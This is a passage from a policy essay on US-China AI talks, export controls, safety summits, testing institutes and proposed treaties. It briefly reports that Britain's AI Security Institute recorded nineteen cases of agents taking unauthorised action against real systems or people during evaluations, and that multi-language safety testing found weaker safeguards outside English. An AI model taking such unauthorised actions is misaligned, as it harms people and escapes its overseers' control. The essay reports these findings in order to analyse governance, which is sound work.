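Official contact has been much more limited. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Donald Trump, AI returned to the US-China agenda alongside trade. He and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, within their regular trade consultations. Using an existing channel was quick, but it could make safety talks depend on the state of the trade talks.

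Trump and Xi came to their Washington summit that month with different messages on AI. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi then used his White House visit to call for safeguards and human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), so Trump had described at best only part of China's position.

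The United States and China nevertheless agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US statement calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, also saw no major breakthroughs but reported that some experts valued working groups that might stop a problem from escalating.

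In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is one of the harder subjects for cooperation in Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, so those exchanges may stay general. The incident channel suits rivals better, but it needs a shared definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

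Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but it rests on Bessent's account, and he mentioned no way of checking compliance. It is unclear whether the round of dialogue due in November took place.

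The two governments disagree more about wider rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs, and China later founded WAICO.

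China's proposals give smaller states a more visible place than Washington's do. They also serve Chinese interests, since a rule against exclusive blocs would count against American chip controls, and a call for UN leadership does not commit Chinese developers to any particular test. The bilateral talks Washington prefers could produce results faster, because they would include the two governments with authority over nearly all frontier developers. But the incident channel, as described so far, runs only between those two governments. If an American model failed dangerously, a third country whose hospitals used it would have no right to the warning Beijing received.

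### Export controls and safety

American chip controls could make an agreement more or less likely. The argument for them is that a longer lead gives the leader more time to work on safety. In the race model, if team A's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.5, its safety effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Bessent has made a version of this argument, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

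The formula, however, uses the leader's margin over the second-placed team, wherever that team is based. An American frontier developer's closest competitor is usually another American company, and restrictions on China do not widen that gap. A lead over China would give developers more time for safety only if the US government got its own developers to slow down together, which it could do with less fear that China would overtake them.

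One argument against controls is that they damage the trust and contact an agreement needs. In the same example, if controls widened the lead to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 0.8, safety effort would fall to 0.5, lower than before. Controls could also push the weaker side to take more risks, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests. And they encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, while they tried to develop alternatives. If those companies succeed, verification tools built into American chips would cover less of China's computing.

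Recent events give some support to both sides. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The presidents still met and, by American accounts, agreed on human involvement in military decisions, so the controls have not made talks impossible. But neither that agreement nor the incident channel, as described, requires inspections. Letting an American inspector into a Chinese data centre would take far more trust than either.

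The argument about buying time is easier to test, because US models already lead the best Chinese open-weight models by several months. The US government could ask developers for much more testing than fits into the voluntary framework's 30 days and still keep that lead.

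## What smaller states contribute to safety agreements

The United States and China could agree on limits for AI without other states, because they have authority over nearly all frontier developers. Smaller states have nonetheless done work that a wider agreement would need. They have brought governments together, tested models and tried to reconcile rival rules. Their testing has produced the most useful results so far, although developers decide how to respond to the findings.

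### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China. The United States and China both signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Other governments |
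|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | 26 countries and the EU signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | Nine countries and the EU signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Dozens signed, but Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 80 countries endorsed it in all |

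In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text did not sufficiently address global governance and national security. Both countries rejoined the signatories in New Delhi, partly because the declaration there required so little of them. It dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its commitments were voluntary. Host countries choose the agenda, and after the Seoul summit they moved it away from catastrophic risk.

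The summit series produced some useful results. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries review the evidence. Its findings were due to inform the New Delhi talks, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok shows the world what ungoverned AI looks like*. A shared account of the evidence doesn't commit anyone to act, but it makes it harder for governments to misunderstand each other.

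### The calls of autumn 2026

Safety returned to the agenda after the testing accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By the next day, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

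The signatories include members of both rival coalitions. Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, Australia and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. So joining one power's coalition has not stopped these governments from working on safety with members of the other. But neither the United States nor China signed, and the list published on 21 September did not include several important middle powers, among them Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed such appeals but said the urgency required practical solutions.

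France got some AI developers to sign, as well as governments. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November, initially had the support of six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI no longer among them.

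The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks;
- support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The last promise is the most interesting because it covers a stage of development that importing states can rarely reach. Governments and companies also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format and to develop rapid alerts about serious incidents.

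The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties, and it leaves open whether its signatories need a cooperation mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also sets no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, which shows that smaller states can get promises from American developers even when the US government does not sign. If a developer breaks its promise, the Call gives those states no remedy beyond embarrassing it.

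### The UN deadline and the Manchester Compact

The United Nations offers much wider membership. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres and the government of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

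The UN has already created two bodies that could help: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, and an independent scientific panel. At the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

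The one-year deadline is not binding, however, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His successor will have to persuade a US administration that has already rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

Britain wants to use a smaller forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both great powers, in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

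- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail should be the easiest to agree on, since Bessent and Xi Jinping have both spoken of human control. Agreement on independent checks will be much harder. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block that part of the text. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Those standards will make Burnham's request clearer.

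Burnham has also presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has some reason to doubt this, because Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica. Britain has no dedicated AI law and wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids passing a law that clashes with the eventual agreement, but it means Burnham is asking other countries for safeguards that British law does not yet require.

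### Testing and the power to act on it

The AI Security Institute is Britain's most valuable contribution. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tests frontier models, sometimes before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, covering biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. In 2025 both companies described weaknesses British testers had found in their safeguards, which the companies then worked to fix.

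Developers give the institute this access voluntarily. It can't demand access to a model or stop a release if it finds something alarming. This arrangement is usual among AI middle powers. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings.

One advantage of voluntary access is that a developer has less reason to hide problems from a tester that can't punish it. But the developer can choose what to show, and the US government can intervene. On its face, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered British officials too. An agreement that relied on foreign testers would therefore need both the US government and the companies to promise access.

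Testing can itself be dangerous, so a government that sets up a testing institute has to be able to contain what it tests. The British institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports. Developers could not comply with a treaty that required them to prove a model safe, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

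An international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first, in 2024, examined Meta's Llama 3.1, checking its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a text it was given. In early 2025, Singapore helped lead a test of the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards were often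 somewhat weaker outside English, which matters to many smaller states because a developer may have done most of its own testing in English. A third exercise, in July 2025, examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

The Llama, Mistral and Gemma models all had downloadable weights, so an institute could take part without special access from a developer. Because these models were already public, members could learn nothing about unreleased models from the tests. The tests were mostly about method. Members found that apparently small choices, such as how they translated a question or which settings they used, could change the scores, and that people had to check the work of automated graders.

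An agreement would depend on these findings, dull as they are. If governments promised not to release a model that scored above some danger threshold, institutes in Tokyo and Nairobi would have to get roughly the same score for the same model. Otherwise a developer could dispute every unwelcome result or choose the most lenient tester. The Paris Call's signatories want the network to help make results comparable, which is probably the most practical task they have given it.

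### Mediating between rival rules

Tran has the most developed theory of how smaller states could mediate. Even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer, and neither great power can reliably verify the other's claims about its AI. Governments therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. Tran compares this to drug regulation, where officials approve medicines based on trials without fully understanding how the medicines work. A country whose procedures both sides trust could gain influence by running them or by translating between different rules.

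Tran sees South Korea, Singapore and India doing this in different ways. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for security and technology. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time but did nothing for AI safety. Tran acknowledges that the waivers depended on American officials, who signalled in mid-2025 that they might withdraw them.

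Singapore practises selective siding, working with different powers on different subjects without committing to either the United States or China. Its voluntary governance framework, first issued in 2019, draws on international principles and technical standards, so companies can use it under several legal systems. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it promoted phrases such as "AI for All", and Tran finds that later negotiations used more of this language about development. The New Delhi summit fits that account, but it also shows that a host can get more states to agree by moving the discussion away from dangerous capabilities.

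The cases show that smaller states can influence vocabulary and standards, but none shows a smaller state auditing an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States, which mediating a safety agreement would probably require. Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim that a central position in a network leads directly to influence.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on which AI safety problems researchers should work on. The resulting paper, "The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities", sorts the problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and experts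 from safety institutes in both the United States and China.

But they came as experts and did not negotiate for their governments, and the document commits neither Washington nor Beijing to anything. Singapore succeeded by finding a subject that people from both countries could discuss, much as Bucknall and colleagues recommend, and publishing the result. That supports a modest version of Tran's theory. Singapore could host technical talks, and perhaps later a joint test of an incident alert, but it is not known whether either government would accept its judgement on a disputed claim.

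A mediator could also help countries recognise each other's safeguards without adopting identical laws. Liu calls this functional equivalence, meaning that different rules and technical methods achieve the same level of security and accountability. For example, a Korean test might satisfy a European requirement if both sides agreed beforehand on what it had to measure. Smaller states can start making such agreements among themselves.

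### A treaty that starts without the great powers

Some researchers think smaller states should go further and sign a binding agreement first, then use trade to bring in the United States and China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition whose members ban dangerous AI development at home, accept checks on one another, and put growing economic pressure on countries that stay outside. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed mechanism, in which an international body would certify whether a country's AI regulation meets common standards. Members would refuse imports whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

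The incentives to join are meant to grow with membership. A certified country could trade freely with other members and buy AI inputs from them. A great power could ignore an agreement with only a few members, but each new member would take away another of its markets or suppliers, until staying out did it more economic harm than joining. The members would therefore not need to persuade Washington or Beijing that the danger was serious.

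The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. But the United States supported the treaty from the start, and companies could develop substitutes at tolerable cost. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is closer to these proposals, because Canada and other smaller states led it without the great powers. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia never did, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they feared Russia. A ban without the great powers can therefore change what most countries do, but it can also lose members when they face a nearby threat.

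The penalties would be especially hard to apply to AI. Refusing American AI would take models away from the members' own hospitals and companies. Withholding Dutch machines or Korean memory would invite the retaliation that has so far kept those governments cautious. The plan would need the EU and several major suppliers to act together for years, though some of them rely on the United States for defence.

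The members' own restraint would also achieve little at first. A promise by Norway not to train a dangerous model would change nothing this year. The same promise from the UAE would matter more, because American companies are filling a very large campus there with chips. A treaty could require host countries to inspect big training runs on their territory, which would make it harder for developers to escape stricter rules by moving abroad. But the United States might withhold further chips from a host that imposed such inspections without its consent.

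Schwab and colleagues also describe Leicht's objection that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. They reply that individual middle powers can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but can build the mechanisms such treaties would need. They think these countries can also close gaps in their own laws without waiting for agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Shared incident definitions and comparable tests would be useful even if the great powers never joined.

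### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House are more pessimistic about agreement in normal times. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Middle powers have also become less willing to accept strict rules because they worry about losing access to AI. A serious accident could weaken this resistance and shorten the time governments have to object.

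The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. But a crisis does not guarantee a good response, as the disjointed handling of COVID-19 showed. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring in place. They recommend preparing treaty texts in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, and giving safety institutes formal duties in an emergency. Chatham House adds that negotiators could draft these texts now and leave enforcement and burden-sharing until governments decide whether to bring the texts into force. This makes drafting easier but postpones the questions on which the great powers disagree most.

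The events of 2026 support the theory only in part. In January, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing sexualised images of women and children and spreading them across borders. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations, but governments never coordinated a response. Just Security called it an easy case, because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression, yet wrote that "the global response still failed". The testing accidents in July did lead to a burst of diplomacy, including the Finnish and Norwegian call, but by early December it had produced declarations and no binding duties. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that neither episode was severe enough, but it is hard to say beforehand how severe a crisis would have to be.

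Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first serious accident is very large. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* favors building on the UN dialogue, which moves slowly but gives every country a seat. The two approaches involve much of the same work. Smaller states can test alert systems and draft agreements before a crisis, and both would be useful even if none comes.

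### Whose priorities

Rules written by rich countries may leave out what poorer ones need most. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who document how international AI governance sidelines poorer countries' priorities. For example, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, with none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee responsible for the convention only in 2025, after the text was final.

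Limited technical capacity in smaller states affects whether a safety agreement would work, as well as whether it is fair. A government with few engineers may see mandatory testing as another burden imposed by countries that already have good AI, and may get more from China's offers of training. To put pressure on anyone, a binding agreement among smaller states would need many such governments to join.

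At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported efforts to keep frontier models under human control and also asked for shared regional pools of processors, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The regional pools could also help keep models under human control, because they could run safety tests on open-weight models in local languages as well as ordinary applications. They would not give their users access to closed models, so those users would still depend on what American developers and better-connected governments chose to share.
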